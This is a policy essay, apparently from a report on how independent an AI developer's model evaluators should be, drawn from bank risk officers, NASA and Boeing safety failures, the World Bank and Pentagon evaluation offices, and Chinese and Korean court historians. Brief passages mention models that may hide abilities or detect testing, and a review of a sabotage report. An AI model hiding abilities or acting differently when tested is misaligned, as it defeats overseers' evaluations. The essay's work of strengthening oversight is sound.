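Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures:

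- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six into an index, using a statistical method that weighted them by what they had in common. Their main outcome measure was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

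The pay measure is rough because banks have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. For other risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest earner. They argue that this assumption overstates those officers' importance and so makes a link with lower risk harder to find.

The larger problem is establishing cause and effect. A bank with a cautious culture may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the officer may not have prevented anything. Alternatively, a bank may hire a strong risk officer because it plans to take large risks, which would hide some of the good the officer does.

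Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each possibility in what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks adjust their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their controls most. Instead, their index stayed lower than other banks' from 1999 to 2009 and rose no faster. That looks more like a lasting difference in culture, which makes it harder to credit the risk officers.

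Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any cultural differences between banks that stay constant. The link with lower risk remained. But a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the riskiest loans in the same year would produce the same pattern. They tested for this with further statistical methods and concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't entirely explain their results, though they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

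They cite a similar finding by Keys and colleagues (2009) about mortgage lenders. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when its risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. The same doubt about cause and effect applies.

The index also doesn't record whether the chief risk officer answered to the chief executive or to the board, so it can't show which reporting line is better. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how banks fared, not whether their risk reports were accurate. A bank may have done well because its risk staff found more problems, reported them more frankly, or had enough authority to make traders listen. The study gives some support for making the head of AI evaluation a senior, well-paid executive, but that is a different reform from moving the team out of the deployment chain.

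A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem, with far fewer companies to compare. If a developer with an independent testing team published franker system cards, its leaders' preference for frankness might explain both the cards and the team.

### What carries over to salaried AI evaluators

A salaried tester doesn't sell reports to clients, so a launch manager can't shop around for a lenient one as a factory in Gujarat could. But a salary doesn't make her neutral. The advisers on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their clients, yet their private estimates were still biased towards them. Her neutrality seems to depend on whether she thinks of herself as working for the launch, which she can do whoever pays her.

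For internal testers, promotion is probably the closest equivalent to the "future business" that some advisers hoped for. Those advisers fully endorsed their client's valuation only 17% of the time, compared with about half for the others, but two-thirds of the changes they proposed would have made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour. A company should therefore judge its testers' independence by which side their disagreements with managers favour, not by how often they disagree.

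Shares are a harder problem, because testers keep them whoever they report to. If a successful launch raises the company's value, a tester who reports to the board gains as much as one who reports to the head of research. Shares also lose value after a disaster, so they don't always encourage a quick release, but they are most likely to when staff expect to sell soon. The laboratory results on pay offer little reassurance here, since an adviser paid by results gained only 50 cents for each $1 million on the price.

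Asking testers to declare their shares may not help and could do harm. In an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, Cain, Moore and Loewenstein reported that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase bias, partly because advisers then feel morally licensed to give biased advice. Paying testers more in cash and less in shares would address the conflict more directly.

Re-checks would also work well for some findings about AI models. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint without warning. But rerunning a test script only shows that the result is repeatable, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution itself. If the original score was too low because the tester gave up after one attempt at each task, an exact rerun will produce the same low score. The second team would need the freedom to try better prompts and more attempts.

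A re-check cannot show whether a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is correct, because there is no measurement to compare it with. This makes paying testers for accuracy risky, since a company could reward only the results it can verify and testers would have a reason to neglect the rest. The case for surprise re-checks is therefore stronger than the case for bonuses based on them.

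Random assignment would also need changes. An AI developer may have only two or three people who can test a model for biological risks, and a tester needs time to learn how a new model works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is costly to learn a client's affairs. A developer could similarly assign testers from a common pool for a whole generation of models. The same specialists might still do the testing, but the launch manager could no longer choose or replace them.

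## What happened when aerospace safety checks answered to programme managers?

Before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, people close to the work had worrying information. It either never reached the final decision-makers or reached them described as already resolved. In all three cases, the staff responsible for checking safety depended on the managers whose work they checked. NASA's history is especially useful because the agency tried to correct this after Challenger, and investigators found 17 years later that little of the correction remained.

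### How Thiokol's "no" became a "yes"

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Approval to fly went from the contractor to Marshall's project managers, then to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

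According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers had learned by the evening before the launch that the temperature at launch could be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past seals on that flight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told his colleagues that this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one. On a conference call that night, Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

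Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and the company rejoined the call and recommended launch.

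Lund said that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night the company found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, showed in questioning Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five of the joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. An approval rule that demands evidence of safety only works if nobody under pressure starts demanding proof of failure instead.

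The objection went no further than Marshall. At about 11:30 p.m. two Marshall managers, Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, called Aldrich about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that matter resolved at his level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been concerned but that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected had he known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. These men had reasons to distance themselves from the decision, but their accounts fit the records of the readiness reviews, which don't mention O-ring problems.

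The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories they measured.

### The safety staff nobody mentioned

The engineers who objected worked for the company that built the boosters. NASA had its own safety, reliability and quality staff to catch such problems, but no witness mentioned them in many hours of testimony. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted in its chapter on the "silent safety program" that nobody had thought to invite any of these staff to the conference call.

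At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

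Safety offices that were thinly staffed and reported to the people they checked missed a pattern that now looks obvious. Engineers found one damaged O-ring of the relevant type in the first nine shuttle flights, but found damage or escaping gas on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Marshall's quality director said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page" once somebody assembles it, but nobody had done so at the time.

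The reporting line doesn't explain everything the commission found, since a separately managed safety team could have made two of the same mistakes. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme manager's level. The director of safety at Johnson Space Center had submitted that change to streamline paperwork. Record-keeping was also poor. NASA had known since 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup seal, but most of the problem reports still listed it as having one, and the error appeared again in a tracking system five weeks after the accident.

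### Independence on paper

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened an office at headquarters in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the new head never got that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for funding. Congress's auditors warned about this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

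In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, and seven more astronauts died. The board that investigated the accident had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. NASA had described one in its briefings, in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

In practice, each programme "bought" safety services from a space centre, so its budget determined how closely anyone checked it. One official at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the shuttle programme on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. Because headquarters signed the certificate of flight readiness for every mission, the formal procedure appeared to include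 an independent check.

Engineers who were worried about the wing asked for pictures of it in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. This time safety staff were on both the team that assessed the damage and the mission's management team, but they were largely silent. The board thought they lacked the resources to do their own analysis. In a meeting, they could either approve the programme engineers' conclusions or argue with people who nearly always knew more.

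The Columbia case also includes a documentation failure that could have happened without anyone intending it. The engineers presented their damage estimate on slides. One slide had a reassuring title about "conservatism" in the test data, and only its last lines showed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in those tests. The 40-minute briefing then became a three-minute item for the mission's managers. The material contained every statement a decision-maker needed, as a system card can even when its summary leaves out a limitation.

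### The technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would write the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready. It alone could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. Waivers had become routine, covering 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle components in NASA's most critical categories. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

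Under the board's design, a programme manager who wanted an exception had to persuade the authority. Giving evaluators a new manager outside the programme would not achieve this if they remained advisers, because they would still have to persuade the programme. The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had by then operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That programme makes its engineers responsible for the safety requirements instead of leaving safety to a separate oversight office.

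Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. I wouldn't put much weight on the gap, because the figures come from a briefing at a forum on launch assurance and the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

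NASA built a version of the technical authority. It first gave named engineers the power to approve or refuse departures from standards. From 2006, it reorganised the system into separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, with funding from outside the programmes and a formal route for taking dissent up to the administrator.

An early test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended in writing against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off part of its tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station. Discovery flew safely that July, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. But he was accountable for the decision and, unlike Moore in 1986, knew exactly who disagreed and why.

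### Diane Vaughan's rival explanation

In the commission's interpretation of the Challenger accident, managers failed to pass on what they knew. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports that this interpretation has dominated later accounts and that academic studies mostly relied on the commission's evidence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew a different lesson in her 1996 book on the launch decision.

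PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US government summary of Vaughan's book, describes two causes she found besides schedule pressure. Knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves, and people minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. She called the second tendency the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without anyone lying or knowingly taking a reckless risk. A team sees that something departs from the design, finds a reason to tolerate it, and flies. The team then treats the safe flight as evidence that the departure is acceptable, and a slightly worse one no longer looks alarming.

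Testimony to the commission supports her. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying with some seal damage, as long as conditions stayed within past experience. The booster project no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it as one, and it didn't reach Aldrich through the anomaly tracking system. Similarly, over the 22 years before the Columbia accident, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

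If Vaughan is right, a new reporting line would not have solved the problem. A safety engineer who reports to headquarters, but has the same training and sees the same run of safe flights, can become used to the same damage. The Columbia investigators, who consulted her, warned that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisation. Lucchesi reports in *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* that Vaughan later said Columbia happened because NASA had never fixed the problems behind Challenger.

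Her account explains why the shuttle kept flying with damaged seals better than it explains the night of 27 January, when the engineers opposed the launch and their managers overruled them. Structure can also slow normalisation. Under the board's proposal, someone outside the programme would decide what counted as an anomaly, so the people most used to a problem could no longer reclassify it themselves.

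AI developers may already face something similar. When a caveat appears in one report after another without affecting any release, people can easily start to treat it as routine. METR's repeated objection about test awareness might be such a caveat.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new aircraft, but it has too few staff to check everything, so it formally authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. NASA had no such arrangement. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing individually. Under a newer scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected and managed them itself. They acted for the FAA in law, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers.

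Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a minor update. For example, it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

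The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, although some of its employees who acted for the FAA knew. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures show that there was a problem before the crashes, but not that pressure caused any particular omission.

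Working outside the company wasn't enough to protect safety specialists' judgments either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. The specialists worked for the government and had no career at Boeing, but their managers were still open to the company's arguments about cost and delay.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act gave the FAA a say over each person a manufacturer chooses for this role, gave those people FAA advisers they can contact directly, and made it illegal for the manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work. It also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through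 salaries and through the rankings that determine whom Boeing lays off first. It also found that some employees hesitated to raise safety concerns.

That finding separates two of the six matters of independence more clearly than anything in the NASA inquiries. Boeing had changed who managed the checkers' daily work, but people who might resent the findings still had some control over the checkers' pay and job security.

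The FAA has kept the arrangement, renewing Boeing's authorisation in 2025 for three years. The agency had taken back the issuing of final airworthiness certificates for each new 737 MAX and 787, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work. Regulators seem to have concluded that they need Boeing's own experts and have to protect them within the company.

### How far the comparison holds

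The most useful warnings in these cases came from people who worked closely with the hardware. Boisjoly had inspected the seals himself, and the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia were already studying the damage. A remote safety office would probably not have noticed either problem sooner. These engineers lacked a way to reach senior decision-makers without their own managers rewording the message, and a rule that uncertainty counts against flying. The official safety staff had weaker information, and their budgets came from the programmes they might have had to oppose.

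Aerospace engineers have agreed limits, which AI evaluators mostly lack. A part has a rated temperature, a certificate lists the requirements it meets, and there is a record when somebody waives a requirement. No US regulator certifies a frontier model before release. An AI developer that copied NASA's technical authority would have to give it standards to enforce, many of which don't exist yet.

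The difference is smaller in the Challenger case, where the argument was about a condition with no agreed limit. Mulloy told the commission that no launch rule covered joint temperature, and that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new one the night before a launch. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't, because he knew only that the cold would take the seals outside past experience. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability could be in much the same position. Without an agreed threshold, whether her concern prevails depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

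All three cases were also chosen because they ended in disaster. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger and 87 times between the two accidents, and its safety staff depended on the programmes throughout. Managers may have overruled worried engineers before some of those flights too, but no commission investigated because the crews returned safely. The Columbia board chose the Navy's reactors and the Air Force's rockets as successes, so those examples have the opposite bias. The inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a dependent check can fail, but they don't show how often it does, or how many disasters a more independent one would have prevented.

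## What does a team lose when it is moved out of the chain?

In the aerospace cases, the people who first saw the danger worked on the hardware, and the official safety staff usually knew less. If an AI developer moves its evaluators away from the people training the model, the evaluators could end up just as poorly informed. A separate team may also struggle to get computing power, and its reports may go unused. A reorganisation could eliminate the team without delaying any product.

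The World Bank and the Pentagon have each kept an evaluation office separate from operations for more than 40 years, and both offices have had some of these problems. But several of the problems came from weak authority, which evaluators can have in any part of an organization.

### The case for staying close to training

Suppose a model takes twelve weeks to train, and a change to the training data in week four makes it more willing to deceive users. A tester who sees every checkpoint notices the shift in its deception score, asks the engineers what they altered, and gets the change reversed with about a week's work lost. If she receives only the finished model, she doesn't find the problem until week twelve. With only one score, she doesn't know when it began, and she may have to ask leadership to repeat eight weeks of training.

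The first tester is more likely to find the problem, and leadership is more likely to act on it because it is easier to fix. She may also report it more candidly, since bad news in week five doesn't threaten anyone's launch. This is an important point in favour of integration, because the usual worry about insiders is that they soften their findings.

Testers who work near the training team can also better judge how far to trust a result. They are more likely to hear that the model has already seen similar questions, that a tool failed in half the attempts, or that a small change to the prompt moves the score by ten points. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it knew what to ask about the model's training, but only Anthropic's staff could find the answer.

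A team moved out of the chain may also lose easy access to computing power. Testing a model on long tasks can require the same scarce chips as training, and a separate team may have to request them from managers who would rather use them for training. Frequent releases make separation a bigger disadvantage. If a developer releases a model every two months, a team that needs three weeks to learn how each one works spends about a third of the cycle catching up.

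However, part of this case is about building better models rather than producing accurate findings. The flaw that the first tester got fixed may never appear in a system card, in which case readers won't learn that the training method can cause it. The tester has also helped shape the model she must later judge.

### The World Bank's evaluators

The World Bank lends money for development, and its Independent Evaluation Group judges whether the Bank's projects and strategies worked. According to Wikipedia's *Independent Evaluation Group*, the group began in 1970 as a unit in the Bank's Programming and Budgeting Department and became more independent of management over time. An outside panel's review for the World Bank (2015) attributes this separation to Robert McNamara, then the Bank's president, who kept the evaluators inside the Bank but had them report to its board so that people would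 believe their findings. Other development banks later adopted the same basic model.

Only the board can appoint or remove the group's head, who cannot take a staff job at the Bank afterwards. In 2015 the head's term was five years and could be renewed once. Reporting to the board protected the head from managers, but the panel objected that a head who wanted a second term might try to please the directors who would decide on it. A second panel's review for the World Bank (2022) reports that the board switched to a single six-year term in 2018.

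Other staff do move between the group and the rest of the Bank. The 2022 panel's list of interviews includes three people in management-side jobs who had previously worked in the evaluation group, two of them as senior evaluation officers, though that is too few to show how common such moves are. The 2015 panel recommended temporary postings to other parts of the Bank to keep evaluators' skills up to date. But an evaluator who hopes for an operations job has a reason not to offend the people who might offer her one.

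The 2015 panel found that the group met international standards for independence and was protected from interference. But the panel often heard that this independence took the form of isolation, and it found relations with managers tense and formal. People said the group routinely turned out reports that were too long and out of date. In one staff survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents rated the group's evaluations as a substantial source of learning, and only 17% rated them that way for learning how to carry out projects. Separation probably explains only part of these low ratings, because Bank staff learn mostly by doing the work and talking to each other. Long reports from a team inside operations might not have scored much better.

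A change to the group's ratings shows more clearly what a team can lose through isolation. In 2005 the evaluators changed how they rated projects to encourage staff to restructure failing ones early. About ten years later, while interviewing staff for a study of how the Bank learns, they discovered that the change hadn't worked and that staff still feared a bad rating if they corrected a project's course. Evaluators who talked regularly with project staff would probably have heard this much sooner. Engineers at AI developers may likewise put off the early repairs that integration is supposed to make easier if they expect a separate team to mark them down.

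After 2015 the group tried to get closer to operations without changing who it reported to. By 2022 it understood independence as informed engagement with staff, no longer as distance from them. For example, evaluators now consult the Bank's country director before evaluating the Bank's work in that country, and they time the evaluation to inform the next country plan. Most country directors the World Bank's panel interviewed found these evaluations timely and useful.

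The evaluators had also stopped giving ratings or recommendations in them. People prefer a reviewer who doesn't grade them, so the directors' approval is weak evidence that the findings became more accurate. An AI developer could likewise make its testers popular by removing the thresholds a model must stay below.

The evaluation group's relations stayed poor with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the Bank that invests in private companies. IFC staff evaluate a sample of 40% of their projects, and the evaluation group then checks and rates the results. From 2017 to 2021 it rated performance unsatisfactory in more than half of cases. IFC objected that the sample reflected its portfolio of five to seven years earlier, which often differed a lot from its current one. IFC also introduced its own measure of expected impact, so the two sides had no shared definition of success.

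Late evaluation is a real problem here, because lessons from old projects may not suit new ones. But staff who keep getting poor ratings also have a reason to dispute the method, and the panel's account doesn't show how much each of these contributed to IFC's objection. AI researchers could make the same objection after months rather than years, because a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

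### Do the Bank's managers use the findings?

World Bank managers use evaluations less than the evaluators would like. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes the evaluation group's complaint that the Bank wasn't acting on its advice, and notes that only the board can hold managers to it. In 2020 the Bank changed how it follows up major evaluations. The evaluators agreed to make fewer recommendations, and managers became responsible for turning each into specific actions and reporting on them every year. The 2022 panel called this a decisive step, but warned that the annual report could become a long list of initiatives that rarely documents what isn't working.

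The group's surveys are less encouraging. A growing majority of the staff who responded said the evaluators' results weren't useful for designing projects, even as the evaluators worked harder to engage them. Few people responded, and the mix of respondents changed from year to year, so the trend may not be real.

Managers do seem to use evaluations that answer a question they already have. In July 2020 the group condensed more than 20 earlier reports into a seven-page note on helping private companies through the pandemic. When the Bank planned its response to the war in Ukraine in 2022, it drew on the group's evaluations of earlier food and financial crises. A separate team at an AI developer could build a similar archive, which would be especially useful if the staff who trained the older models had moved on.

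Neither panel proposed putting the evaluators back under management. The World Bank's 2015 panel called many parts of the wider system "broken", yet its first recommendation was to keep the evaluators independent. The panels may have leaned towards independence because each reported to the board committee that oversees the evaluators and included a former board member. In the evaluators' surveys, board members rated their work more highly than operational staff did.

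### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a closer match for AI evaluators, because the office is meant to find problems before the military spends billions on a weapon. Operational testers judge whether a weapon is useful in combat, which is harder than checking whether it meets its specifications.

Congress created the office in 1983, and its director reports to lawmakers every year on the progress of major weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The office is kept apart from the people who buy weapons because a service that has spent years developing an aircraft shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works. The annual report also lets bad news reach people outside the department.

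The office still depends on the services, because they conduct the tests that it oversees. It also relies on a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, for test data. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked whether the Pentagon needed its own repository. An evaluator with a legal mandate to inspect a weapon can also lack the secure workspace to do so, and GAO asked whether the test office needed more such space for overseeing classified programmes.

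On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered large cuts to the office. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant and non-essential functions were affecting the military's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

The complaint about delay is plausible, since extra tests and reviews take time. To establish it, the Pentagon would have to compare programmes under the office's oversight with similar ones outside it, and count the faults the oversight caught as well as the months it added. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said there was no evidence the department had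 assessed their effects.

GAO's figures for authorised civilian posts show how fast the office shrank, and that it later recovered some of them:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
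| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other reports give higher figures for the office's size before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled.

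The memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, as acting director. Quade knew the work, but he came from one of the services whose tests the office oversees.

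### What happened after the cuts

The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Some had merged or been cancelled, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight, but the office decided that others no longer needed it. The programmes it dropped from operational-test oversight included the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army wants as a partial replacement for its Black Hawk helicopters. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aircraft as one of the Army's highest priorities.

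The staff who evaluate weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle.

This is evidence that the check has weakened, but it does not yet show that the weapons are worse. People who have lost most of their colleagues have reason to emphasise the damage, and a year is short compared with the life of a weapons programme. At the time of the cuts, former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

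Hegseth could cut the office this deeply without stopping work on any weapon. Removing two-thirds of the engineers from a bomber programme would soon have delayed it, and its supporters in Congress would have complained. The harm from removing testers may not show until a weapon fails, and even then it can be hard to trace the failure to the cuts. An AI company's safety team is vulnerable for the same reason, and usually lacks the protection of an act of Congress.

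Hegseth, the defence secretary, couldn't cancel the duties that Congress had given the office by law, but he could still cut the staff who carried them out. He aimed his cuts at "non-statutory" functions, and the office must still oversee all major acquisition programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost. Its duty to oversee weapons bought through a newer, faster route is less explicit, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require that oversight. GAO also asked whether the director had enough power to decide how many staff the office needs.

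AI developers' safety rules can have similar gaps. OpenAI, for example, decided that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a "frontier" model. Changing who the evaluators report to wouldn't close that gap, because the gap is in the rule itself.

### Separation or weak authority?

A simple way to tell which of these losses come from separation is to imagine the same evaluators, with the same budget and powers, reporting to the head of research. If a problem would remain, separation did not cause it.

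A team inside the chain would mostly avoid late and incomplete information. Mark Chen gave earlier involvement as his reason for putting OpenAI's safety teams under research. But the remarks that The Next Web quotes don't include an example of a flaw that testers missed or found too late because of their place in the organization, so the change isn't itself evidence that the old arrangement was failing.

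A developer could also fix part of this problem without moving anyone. It could give a separate team checkpoints, training logs and a place in research meetings, though it couldn't order engineers to share their casual doubts. The World Bank's evaluators made their country evaluations more timely by changing when they did them.

A team with access can still be overruled. The teams that tested GPT-4o had access to the model and to the executive who refused them more time, but they lacked the power to insist on it. Closer integration with research wouldn't have given them that power.

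Superalignment is limited evidence that separate safety teams get starved of resources, although people who hold that view often cite the share of computing power OpenAI promised it. The team wasn't responsible for clearing current models for release. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was complaining about the company's priorities, and a head of research with the same priorities could have given the team just as little. His statement is also one side of a dispute, although he was in a good position to know how the company treated his team.

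The closures of OpenAI's safety teams offer some support for integration, because the group that ran pre-release tests outlasted the others. One likely reason is that OpenAI needed its results to launch. It is harder for a company to abolish a team whose work it needs to ship than one that gives advice.

But that protection comes from the launch rule, and a separate team can have it too. If a company can't release a model without a signed report from its evaluators, closing the team stops the releases, whoever the team reports to. The rule would have to specify what the report must cover, or the company could cut the staff and still get the signature, roughly as the Pentagon cut its test office's staff but kept the office's legal duties. A company can also reorganise a team whose work it needs, as the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team shows.

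Control over its budget may matter more for a team's survival than its distance from operations. The World Bank's evaluators present their work programme and budget to the board every year, and have remained a large unit for decades despite bad reviews from the staff they evaluate. The Pentagon's test office is also separate from the people who buy weapons, but the defence secretary, who is also responsible for those people, could cut its staff with a memo. The two institutions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that a developer gains little by moving its evaluators out of research if the executive above both teams can still shrink the evaluation team to speed up research.

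Computing power falls in between. An integrated team can borrow chips from colleagues informally, which a separate team may find hard. But colleagues take the chips back when training falls behind schedule, which is also when testers are likely to be short of time. A fixed allocation that research managers can't reclaim would help either team, provided somebody outside research checks that the team receives it.

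## Who should keep the record when the organisation has a reputation to protect?

A tester who is too far from the engineers may never find the problem. A record-keeper mostly has to write down the tests other people have run and the decisions they have made, but her record can still fail if someone with a reputation to protect reads it too early, cuts it or withholds it, or if nobody reads it. Royal courts in China and Korea, the US State Department, chemical testing laboratories and government statistics offices have all faced these failures and tried different remedies.

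### Rulers who asked to read their own records

In Tang China (618–907), court diarists wrote down what the emperor said and did, and a History Office used their diary to compile an official account of each reign. By custom, the emperor did not read the diary.

According to the *Zizhi Tongjian*, a chronicle that the scholar Sima Guang finished in 1084, Emperor Taizong asked his diarist Chu Suiliang in 642 whether he could see the entries about himself. Chu answered that he had never heard of a ruler doing so. The next year Taizong obtained a compiled history from the minister who supervised the historians. He found it evasive about the day in 626 when he had two of his brothers killed on his way to the throne. He told the historians to write plainly, but he also explained to them that the killings had saved the state.

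Emperor Wenzong made a similar request in 839. His diarist, Wei Mo, refused, arguing that historians who expect the emperor to read their work will leave things out, and later generations will then have no reason to believe the record. Wenzong replied that he had read the diary before. The rule therefore depended on whether the official keeping the diary was willing to refuse.

Later officials who liked stories about brave historians wrote these accounts, so the dialogue may be partly invented. In an older story, best treated as legend, a minister in the state of Qi kills one scribe after another for recording that he murdered his ruler, and gives up when the next scribe writes the same words.

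The Tang diarists also lacked full access. By the late seventh century they had to leave the room before the emperor and his chief ministers discussed confidential business. In 693 the ministers began writing their own account of those discussions, so the people who made the most important decisions also wrote the record of them.

Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1910) had stronger protections. Historians attended the king's meetings and kept private drafts, and a special office compiled the official record only after the king died. In 1431 and again in 1438, King Sejong asked to read the record of the reign of his father, King Taejong, and his ministers talked him out of it both times. That record describes how Taejong fell off his horse in 1404 and told his attendants not to let the historian know.

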